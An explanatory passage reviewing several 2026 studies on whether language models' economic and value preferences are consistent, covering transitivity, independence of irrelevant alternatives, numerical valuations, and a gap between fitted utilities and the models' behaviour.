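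Language models can also satisfy one consistency condition and fail another. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores for choices between investment portfolios ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. This condition differs from the independence axiom for gambles, so violating it doesn't by itself show that a model violates the expected-utility axioms.

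Asking for amounts is a more demanding test than asking for choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This matters for software that uses such judgments to choose for a person, because the choice may depend on which questions the software asked.

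*Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements that models had to compare, to see whether their preferences carried over to new cases. It found less coherence than earlier tests had suggested. Reasoning before answering affected coherence more than model size did.

Even coherent answers may not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities it fitted and the models' behaviour when the outcomes were used as incentives. These tests also do not show that limited computation causes the inconsistencies. Language models learn from text by many people with conflicting preferences, which could make the models' choices inconsistent even with unlimited computation.
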